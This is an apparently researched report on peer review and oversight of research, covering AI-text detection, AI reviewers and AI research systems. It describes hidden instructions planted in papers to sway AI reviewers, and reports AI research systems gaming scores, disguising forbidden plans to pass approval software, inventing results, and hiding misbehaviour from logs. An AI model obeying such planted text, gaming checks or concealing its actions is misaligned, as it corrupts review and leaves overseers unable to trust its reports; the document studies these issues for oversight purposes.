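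A fee could make authors pay for the reviewers' time they use. At $100 an hour, 16 hours of review would cost $1,600, far above the IJCAI fee and more than many researchers could afford. A deposit might work better. Suppose a conference took $500 and returned it if the paper passed a first screen. An author with a 90 per cent chance of passing would expect to lose $50, and one with a 30 per cent chance would expect to lose $350. The screen would have to be reasonably accurate, and poorer authors would still need a way to postpone the payment.

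Requiring authors to review makes the supply of reviews grow with the number of submissions. If every paper needs four reviews, one author of each paper could write four. But if a fifth of papers have no qualified author, as at ICLR, one author of each remaining paper must write five. ICML also requires authors with four or more submissions to review personally unless exempt. To discourage careless work, NeurIPS allows its chairs to withhold reviews from authors who are late with their own, and in 2025 it rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. In 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of the total, because authors had broken its rules on AI-written reviews (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

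Early rejection saves the most reviewing hours. CSPaper, an online forum for researchers, counts about 29,000 submissions to AAAI 2026 and 13,000 rejections in the first phase. If each rejected paper received two reviews instead of four, reviewers saved about 104,000 hours, at four hours per review. The forum also predicted that many of these papers would go straight to ICLR. If they did, some of the work saved at AAAI moved to ICLR's reviewers. Conferences could limit this by sending a paper's earlier reviews along when it is resubmitted, so that the next reviewers would not have to start again.

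Asking authors to rank their own submissions could improve decisions without extra reviews. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions have grown much faster than the pool of good reviewers. Weijie Su proposed a method in 2021 in which organisers change reviewers' average scores as little as possible to make them fit the author's ranking. If an author ranks paper A above paper B, but A scores 5 and B scores 6, both scores become 5.5. Su showed that under certain assumptions the author does best to rank honestly. In a trial on 2,592 submissions to ICML 2023, the adjusted scores were better estimates than the raw averages of how reviewers in general would rate a paper. However, organisers cannot tell from a ranking whether all of an author's papers are weak, and the method saves no reviewing time.

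Splitting one piece of research into many papers can get around several of these limits. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes the conference's new rules against "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. ICLR has also found authors submitting near-copies of the same paper without citing the others. Hiemstra would replace open submission with invited speakers. That would remove the queue of papers awaiting review, but organisers can invite only people they have heard of.

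### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. For 2026 the chairs required authors to write the final paper substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. Authors could use AI in the underlying research, but they had to declare how they used it and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs argued that AI-written text shifts the work of verification onto reviewers and adds little to a paper that consists of argument (NeurIPS, 2026).

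The chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector. It divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2 per cent) scored 100 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent of papers the year before. Because Pangram flags whole passages, a paper can score 100 per cent even if people wrote some of its sentences.

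A few AI-written sentences might trigger a flag on a long passage, so the chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. Only about 2 per cent of papers then received the maximum score. The chairs based their decisions on these lower scores and other evidence.

| Score with 100-word passages | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
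| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one above this score, or another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None of the above | 123 | Rejected unless authors proved compliance |

The first three groups, 178 papers or 18.4 per cent of submissions, were rejected without review and normally without appeal. Authors in the last group had until 15 June to supply an online version history. In it, they had to identify a draft from before they used AI, another from just after its largest edits, and the final text. They also had to show that AI had added no substance and that people had checked its changes.

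The chairs cited audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, or about one of the 969 papers. As a check, they ran it on 159 pre-ChatGPT papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored as high as 50 per cent. Finding no false positives in 159 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9 per cent, which would be about 18 of the 969.

Neither test shows whether an author broke the rule, because papers from 2022 contain no AI editing. An author can write her own argument, have AI correct the English and stay within the rule. The chairs tested this distinction by having GPT-5.5 edit or write text in 12 ways, using passages from ten papers. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones, but ten samples of each kind are too few to rule out an error rate of one in four.

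One rejected researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24 and 69 per cent, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The researcher did not claim that AI had written the papers. All the scores were below 80 per cent, but if the settings were the same, the highest would have been enough to reject a paper whose authors had declared no AI use.

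The appeals procedure also has a weakness. The published rule told authors to declare their use of AI but did not tell them to keep drafts, so an honest author who had overwritten her early versions could not prove her case. The 178 authors or groups with no normal appeal had no chance to try. The chairs had already argued that reviewers should not have to do the extra work of making finer distinctions, and they expect such records to become standard. Others require stronger evidence. ICLR (2025) would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, and the Office of Research Integrity tells universities that a detector's output cannot by itself prove misconduct. Losing a place at a conference is a much lighter penalty than a misconduct finding, which is some reason to accept weaker proof.

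Rejecting 178 papers saved about 2,850 reviewer hours under the earlier assumptions, but the chairs did not learn whether those papers were worse than the rest. They could have tested this by sending 30 of them, chosen at random, to reviewers who did not know about the flags, and comparing the scores with those of ordinary submissions. The test would have taken 480 reviewer hours.

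## Using AI systems as reviewers and checkers

An AI system can review a paper in minutes for less than a dollar, so conferences and funders that are short of reviewers have a reason to use one. Using one is another form of delegation, and an editor who cannot judge a paper herself is no better able to judge an AI system's review of it.

An editor may not know that she has delegated a review to AI, because many reviewers use it without telling anyone. Some conferences openly offer their reviewers an AI tool, and one large conference has published its own AI reviews, labelled as AI, beside the human ones.

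### Reviewers who use AI secretly

In November 2025, authors at ICLR complained about reviews that seemed machine-written, and a researcher offered a bounty on social media for an analysis. Pangram, whose detector NeurIPS later used on position papers, did the analysis. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

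ICLR publishes its reviews, so Pangram could run them all through EditLens, a model that sorts text into five grades from fully human to fully AI-generated. To measure false alarms, Pangram also ran the model on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. The model wrongly graded about one in 1,000 of these as lightly edited by AI, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully generated. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about eight false alarms among the ICLR 2026 reviews.

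Like NeurIPS's check on old papers, this test does not measure how often the detector mistakes a review that a person wrote and a chatbot polished for one that a chatbot generated. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently labelled polished human reviews as AI-written. EditLens tries to distinguish the two, but the error rates come from Pangram, which sells the detector. Pangram also advertises, in *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026*, that it worked with ICLR's organisers to identify AI-generated papers and reviews.

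ICLR acknowledged the complaints in a statement that November but gave no figure. The organisers later ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. ICLR has not published the share of reviews flagged, so the 21 per cent figure remains one company's estimate.

ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer one of two rules on AI use. The strict rule banned AI altogether, and the lenient one allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. The organisers used three methods to estimate how many reviewers broke the ban. In one, they hid instructions in papers under the strict rule for any AI system reading the file to include two particular phrases in its output. They drew the phrases from a list of about 170,000, so the chance that any of the 53,000 reviews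 would contain both by accident was about one in 10,000.

| Method | Evidence of AI use under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | About 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers who responded |
| Pangram's detector, on a sample | About 48% of reviews |

The hidden phrases caught only people who gave the whole file to an AI system and kept the phrases in their review. Agarwal and colleagues count 506 such reviewers, 51 of whom had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The survey left out reviewers whom the organisers had already caught, and some respondents may have lied. The detector's figure may be too high, because the ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now rewrite sentences. A funder that used hidden phrases could be confident that the reviewers it punished had broken the rule, but it would probably miss most of those who broke it.

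### What the trials measured

The table lists the main trials, including one planned by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder. None of them measures whether the research later replicates or proves useful.

| Trial | What the AI system does | What the trial measures |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Sends reviewers private suggestions | Revisions, clarity of reviews, acceptance rates |
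| AAAI-26 | Writes one official review per paper | Perceived helpfulness, planted errors found |
| ICML 2026 | Helps reviewers as the lenient rule allows | Scores, decisions, perceived quality of reviews |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Answers reviewers' questions on the review site | Perceived quality of reviews |
| UKRI, announced in 2026 | Assesses past grant applications | Agreement with human decisions |

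Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected half of 44,831 reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference for feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). A chain of five language models looked for vague comments, rude remarks and questions the paper already answered. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and the papers' authors never saw them. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group.

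In a blind comparison, two researchers preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but these cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Across the whole feedback group, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group, and acceptance rates did not differ significantly. The system seldom corrected misunderstandings, because its designers required it to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. The trial therefore shows that a 2024 model could make some reviews clearer, but not whether it made them more accurate.

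AAAI went much further, using an AI system to review 22,977 papers in less than a day at under $1 each, with computing donated by OpenAI (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Every paper also had at least two human reviews, and the AI review gave no score. The system examined the argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. At that price, reviewing the 60,000 submissions reported for ICLR 2027 would cost less than $60,000.

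In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, for spotting technical errors, was 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor points more and contained more technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. Only 13.8 per cent of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to answer, so the survey may over-represent those with strong opinions.

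Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant one flaw in each of 783 copies of published papers. The system found 64 per cent of the flaws, compared with 43 per cent for a model given a single prompt. It found 76 per cent of the correctness errors but only 45 per cent of the flaws in how papers presented their significance. Human reviewers did not take the same test, but Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews pointed out an inserted flaw.

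The test did not measure false alarms, which matter just as much to an editor. Suppose one paper in ten has a serious error, and the system catches 64 per cent of these but also reports a serious error in 30 per cent of sound papers. Among 1,000 papers, it would flag 64 correctly and 270 wrongly, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would be wrong about four times out of five.

ICML ran a trial to test whether the rule on AI changes decisions. The organisers randomly moved a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the lenient rule to the strict one. They accepted 27.0 per cent of papers under the strict rule and 26.5 per cent under the lenient rule, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the lenient rule were about 7 per cent longer and area chairs rated them slightly higher, but about half of the difference in ratings disappeared after adjusting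 for length.

This is reassuring about the lenient rule, but less so about AI use itself, because so many reviewers ignored the rules. By Pangram's count, the strict rule raised the share of human-written reviews from 37 to 59 per cent, so it changed only about one review in five. Allowing for chance, AI could still have raised the scores in those reviews by about a quarter of a point. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues (2024) found that borderline papers at an earlier ICLR were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if one of their reviews was AI-assisted. Emi also found higher scores in reviews with more AI text. Neither study assigned AI use at random, so both results may arise because lenient reviewers use AI more.

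The NeurIPS experiment should show more clearly how reviewers use AI. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteers, paper by paper, to review without AI help, with an AI system they can question freely, or with a more structured version of that system. The site logs every exchange with the AI, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from. Volunteers in the first group could still use an outside chatbot.

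UKRI plans to compare its past funding decisions with what an AI system would have concluded about the same applications. The results will be hard to interpret because human panels also disagree with each other. The two NeurIPS committees described earlier disagreed on about a quarter of papers, so an AI system that disagreed with past decisions equally often might be as good as a second panel. Perfect agreement would be suspicious, because the model may have learned from its training data which applicants later published the work. UKRI could avoid this problem by testing only applications more recent than the model's training data.

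### What software can check

Some checks need little or no judgment. The program statcheck reads the test results in a psychology paper and recalculates each *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if no effect exists. If a paper reports a *t* statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom, the *p*-value should be about 0.07. Printing 0.03 instead makes a nonsignificant result look significant. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran the program on eight psychology journals and found at least one inconsistency in half of the papers with results the program could read. In one paper in eight, an error might have changed a conclusion. Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts later found that inconsistencies fell steeply at journals that ran statcheck during peer review.

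An even simpler test, by Nick Brown and James Heathers, needs only the reported average and the sample size. If 20 people answer a question in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 is impossible.

Conferences already use software to look for invented references. It is harder to check whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for. Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge (2015) pooled studies in which people compared citations in medical papers with the original sources. About a quarter of the citations contained some error, and about one in eight was seriously wrong. A language model can make the same comparison, but it may misread the text.

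Image-checking software compares the pictures in a paper with each other or with a database. Sholto David, whose complaint led to the Dana-Farber settlement, tested one such program on papers from a toxicology journal that he had already searched by eye. It found nearly all of the 63 suspicious papers he had identified and 41 that he had missed. A person still has to decide whether a repeated image is a mistake, a legitimate reuse or fraud.

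Rerunning code is slower because the code often doesn't run. Ana Trisovic and colleagues (2022) tried to run more than 9,000 files of research code from a public archive. At first 74 per cent failed, and 56 per cent still failed after automatic repairs. AI systems can now do much of the repair work, but finding errors in the analysis is a different task. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to teams that reproduced social-science papers without AI, with AI help, or with a chatbot leading the work. The teams without AI found the most major errors, though today's systems are much more capable than the chatbots in that experiment.

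A scientist who invents a complete dataset and then analyses it correctly would still pass all of these checks.

### Formal proofs

Mathematicians can get a much stronger guarantee from a proof assistant such as Lean. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. The reader has to trust only the kernel, which experts can examine, and the axioms, which Lean can list.

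Human referees cannot always check a proof completely. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but could not check all of the computer calculations. In 2014 Hales and his colleagues completed a formal proof using proof assistants, which are programs that check each logical step.

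Lean's kernel checks the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the paper. Suppose a researcher wants to prove something about every number strictly between 0 and 1 but mistakenly declares the numbers as whole numbers. No such whole numbers exist, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them. Definitions can also mislead readers who expect the textbook ones. For convenience, Lean's standard library sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0, whereas textbooks leave it undefined.

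A mathematician therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. This may take an hour when checking the proof would take a year, so the software still saves most of the reviewing. Reading the statement matters most when an AI system has written both it and the proof. An error that makes a theorem easier also makes a successful proof more likely, so these errors will be more common in the statements that get proved than in all the statements attempted.

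### When author and reviewer use the same model

A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose an author's draft contains 100 errors, and she fixes the 64 that an AI system finds. A different system that is equally skilled, and whose misses are independent of the first system's, would catch about 23 of the remaining 36. If the conference checks the submitted paper with the same system the author used, it may find very few of them, because that system tends to miss those errors.

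Authors increasingly check their drafts this way. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) describes a Google tool that gave authors feedback before the ICML deadline. ICML did not share the feedback with reviewers, but authors and reviewers could still use similar models.

Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

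Language models may also favour machine-written text. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models rated their own summaries above those by people or other models, even when human judges saw no difference in quality. Emi, by contrast, found that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI text received lower scores, but most of the reviewers were people, and the papers may have been worse. A conference could test its own system by having AI rewrite some human papers without changing their content, then comparing the two versions' scores.

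Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden text instructing them, for example, to give only positive comments. In an experiment by Rui Ye and colleagues (2024), hidden text raised a model's average rating of papers from 5.3 to 8.0 out of 10. Software can exclude white text on a white page by reading the page as an image.

ICML's trap suggests that hidden instructions often fail. The two phrases appeared in only about 2.9 per cent of reviews under the lenient rule, although 91.5 per cent of the reviewers surveyed in that group said they had used AI. The models may have ignored the instructions, or reviewers may have used AI only to polish their own text. A hidden request for praise could still influence a review without leaving a detectable phrase.

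Visible text tailored to an AI reviewer's preferences is harder to filter out. If a system tends to reward long lists of extra experiments, applicants will learn to promise them whether or not the research needs them. Funders can at least test an AI reviewer more thoroughly than most human specialists would tolerate. They can submit the same proposal 50 times, change the applicant's university, or insert a known flaw every month and see whether the system finds it.

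### What funders allow

NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, though NIH may make exceptions for technology a reviewer needs for accessibility. NSF's narrower *Notice to Research Community* (2023) bars reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to an AI tool the agency has not approved, but they may still ask a chatbot about published research. Taylor's *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (2023) reports that NSF had approved no tools at the time. UKRI's 2024 policy also told assessors not to use generative AI in their assessments, so UKRI's planned trial would test official machine review while private use remained banned.

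The American rules are mainly meant to protect confidentiality, because an AI company might store an applicant's unpublished ideas or train a model on them. A funder could remove most of this risk by running a model on its own computers. Some editors would still object. Jackson, Williams and colleagues keep a ban at two medical journals, partly because editors cannot verify which kind of tool a reviewer used (*AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, 2026). They add that even a private tool might carry a manuscript's ideas into the reviewer's later work.

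Applicants also need someone to hold responsible. When the Estonian Research Council announced a test of AI evaluation, Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice rector for research, pointed out that human experts declare their conflicts of interest and risk their reputations. In ERR News' *Prorector*, she asks how an applicant could challenge a decision that relied on an AI assessment whose reasoning nobody can establish.

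Such disputes have already begun over undeclared use of AI. The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation* reports that the EU Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a Polish company complained that outside experts had used AI systems to evaluate its bid for EU funding. Srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte* reports that a Croatian committee that hears complaints about the national science foundation's grants found justified suspicion that reviewers had written assessments with AI.

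NIH and NSF enforce their rules largely through confidentiality agreements that reviewers sign. ICML's reviewers had also agreed to their rule, but more than a fifth of those surveyed under the ban admitted breaking it. An approved tool that recorded each exchange, as the NeurIPS one does, would let a funder see how reviewers had used it. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a reviewing service for language-technology conferences encourages reviewers to try a purpose-built tool. Reviewers who want a machine to write the whole assessment would still have a reason to use another tool.

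## Which mechanisms could oversee research done by AI in bulk

Funders developed the mechanisms described in earlier sections for human researchers, who produce work slowly and have careers to lose. AI research systems now do some of the same work much faster. The most detailed figures on how much they do are self-reported and come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use their own models to help develop the next ones.

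### How much work the systems do

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI systems for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the systems had run for less total time than the staff worked. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

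Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 AI research systems worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they worked as many hours as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the 26 per cent figure on internal records such as Slack messages.

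Running time is a poor guide to progress, and an estimate by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, is a better one. After studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

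Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, meanwhile, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of work, but they suggest that output is growing faster than useful results, which would leave overseers with more to check for every advance. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

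### Research that only an expert can grade

Conference acceptance is a weak test of AI-written papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took a central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave it to an AI research system, and asked researchers who wrote the submissions to grade the result. The system could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

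One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each, a system running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full access to the web. People fixed a software bug, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not suggest how to answer the question.

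The graders rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. The systems had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed processors and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the second paper, the system tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

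Each system could also ask a copy of itself to referee its drafts. In about fifteen rounds, the referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The systems responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to mislead the graders. They found five cases in which subordinate copies invented or misreported results, all of which the copy in charge caught.

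The team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, though Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions are still a tiny sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team disclosed that they had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do this kind of research. By late September METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores may already be out of date.

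### Research that a computer can score

AI research systems did much better when software could score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested them on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as intended. The study covered ten known failures, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five systems running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small language model. Each system proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score, and shared the score with the others.

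A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model answered honestly 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one test sharply lowered the overall score. With two tests, a method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one and 10 per cent on the other scores 30 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

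They also kept one test hidden from the systems and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

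Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. On average, the systems overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The systems' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above that method's true score by chance.

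Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, a system resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the software that approved proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision on each suspicious record, so the count may leave out cheating that it is poor at recognising.

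Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so the contrast probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. In the alignment study, someone had already decided what counted as success, whereas the NeurIPS questions required the system to decide what evidence would answer them. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research is most dangerous on tasks that people supervise poorly, because errors can pass unnoticed.

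### How an AI research system differs from a funded scientist

When an investigator hands work to an AI research system, she adds another delegation to the chain from the legislature to the laboratory. She and her university still answer to the funder, but she may know little about how the system reached its result.

Copies of a model such as Claude tend to make the same mistakes because they differ mainly in their instructions, whereas human scientists differ in training, habits and opinions. In the alignment study, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing agreement with users' false beliefs used the same basic approach. This similarity makes errors harder to detect by comparing results, but it makes some easier to correct. An inspector who finds a fault in one copy can look for it in all the others, whereas catching one dishonest scientist reveals little about the rest.

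An AI research system's work is also easier to record than a human scientist's. Software can log every command the system runs and every file it changes, whereas a laboratory notebook contains only what the scientist chose to write down. Computational work is also often inexpensive to repeat. But logs are useful only if the system cannot alter them or learn to keep its actions out of them. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

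Scientists often comply because they want another grant, a promotion or the respect of colleagues. An AI research system has no career, and there is little reason to expect the threat of exclusion from funding to deter it. Its developer can retrain or replace it, but doing so is closer to choosing a different agent than to giving the existing one an incentive to comply.

### Does principal-agent theory apply?

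In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield use the economics of contracts to argue that the goal a designer gives an AI system is incomplete in the same way as nearly all contracts, because it does not say what to do in every situation. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and there is a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract did not mention it, because law, custom and the likely reaction of other people fill the gap. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply such unwritten terms.

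The approval software in the alignment study had a similar gap. It enforced three constraints on the use of test data and help from larger or more advanced models, but none covered resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A scientist would know that this was against the spirit of the exercise, although some scientists do much the same when they reanalyse data until something is significant.

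In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies principal-agent theory and the law of agency to AI. He finds that both describe the problems well, including hidden information and the discretion a principal has to grant. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret. He recommends making AI systems' activities more visible and working out who is liable for harm.

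In a 2020 essay on this literature's relevance to AI risk, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson objected more broadly that its models rarely consider an agent far more capable than its principal and usually assume that someone can enforce the contract. The theory also treats the agent's interests as given, while a developer partly shapes an AI system's behaviour through training. Many failures also have causes other than shirking. The systems that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor judgment, which no reward or penalty would have corrected during the project. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to monitor than how to motivate an AI system.

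### One test for each mechanism

If AI multiplies the amount of research by a hundred, an oversight mechanism will keep working only if the supply of whatever it depends on also grows, or if the mechanism can handle the extra research without more of it. The table applies this test to the mechanisms discussed so far.

| Mechanism | What it relies on | Does this grow with output? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Specialists' time | No |
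| Staged awards | An early sign of later success | Yes, if software can measure it |
| Competition | Rivals that make different mistakes | Not if the rivals are copies |
| Audit | Trustworthy records and someone to read them | Records do, human readers do not |
| Sanctions | Someone who has something to lose, and a fair chance of detection | No |
| Replication | Computing or laboratory work | Computing can, laboratories grow slowly |
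| Machine checks | Computing and a clear standard | Computing can, standards need people |
| Intermediaries | Independence, access and expert staff | No, but they can test the checks instead of every output |

Expert review is the first mechanism to fail as the volume of research grows. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because careful grading takes an expert days. At 16 hours each, reviewing 100,000 papers would take 800 person-years. A funder can keep expert review by limiting how much experts read, for instance by accepting only a few papers from each team, but it would then know little about the rest of the research.

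Staging works well where a result can be scored quickly. In the alignment study, the funder or its software could decide whether to continue with a method after half an hour of training. On open-ended questions, early results were misleading. Kirgis and colleagues set a 48-hour minimum for exploration before writing, but let a copy of the system waive it. One system settled on its method after five hours. Both systems abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, so a reviewer who stopped projects because of early results would have reinforced the mistake.

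Competition between copies of a model may produce more attempts without much more variety, and part of the winning score will often be luck. A funder can correct for luck cheaply by retesting only the leading entries on new data, no matter how many entries there were. To get different approaches, it could require some teams to use another company's model, although models from different companies also share many errors.

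Sanctions have to fall on the people or companies responsible for a system. They could work better as output grows, because someone who releases many flawed papers has more chances to be caught. If each flawed paper independently carried the one-in-35 risk, estimated earlier, of a university finding, a laboratory that released 100 would have about a 94 per cent chance of at least one finding. But the risk per paper would fall if the number of investigators did not grow with the number of papers. Many errors by AI systems would also count as honest mistakes, which misconduct rules do not punish.

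Whether a funder can afford replication also depends on the kind of research. Retraining all 1,601 models in the alignment study would take about 800 processor-hours, so a funder could afford to repeat the whole study. Repeating 100,000 laboratory studies at $50,000 each would cost $5 billion. Where rerunning the work is cheap, the funder still needs tests with new data.

Machine checks are the easiest mechanism to expand, and they work best on formal proofs. Machine checks of other work raise false alarms that people must resolve. At the rate in the earlier illustration, an AI reviewer would wrongly flag 27,000 of 100,000 papers. A funder could demand stronger evidence before sending a case to a person, but it would then miss more real errors.

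### What a random sample can find

Since people cannot read everything, a funder might check a random sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of outputs are flawed and that a check finds a flaw half the time. Each check then has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one, so the chance of at least one find in *n* checks is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

The chance of finding at least one flawed output reaches 95 per cent at 598 checks. That chance is about the same for ten million outputs as for 100,000. But among 100,000 outputs, those checks will reveal, on average, only about three of the 1,000 flawed ones.

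A sample works best for measuring a common fault. If 20 per cent of outputs had the flaw and checks caught half of the flawed outputs they examined, the same 598 checks would find about 60 cases. A funder that knew this detection rate could estimate the true rate of the flaw to within about five percentage points. If the cases had a single cause, such as a faulty step that every copy used, the funder could fix it everywhere.

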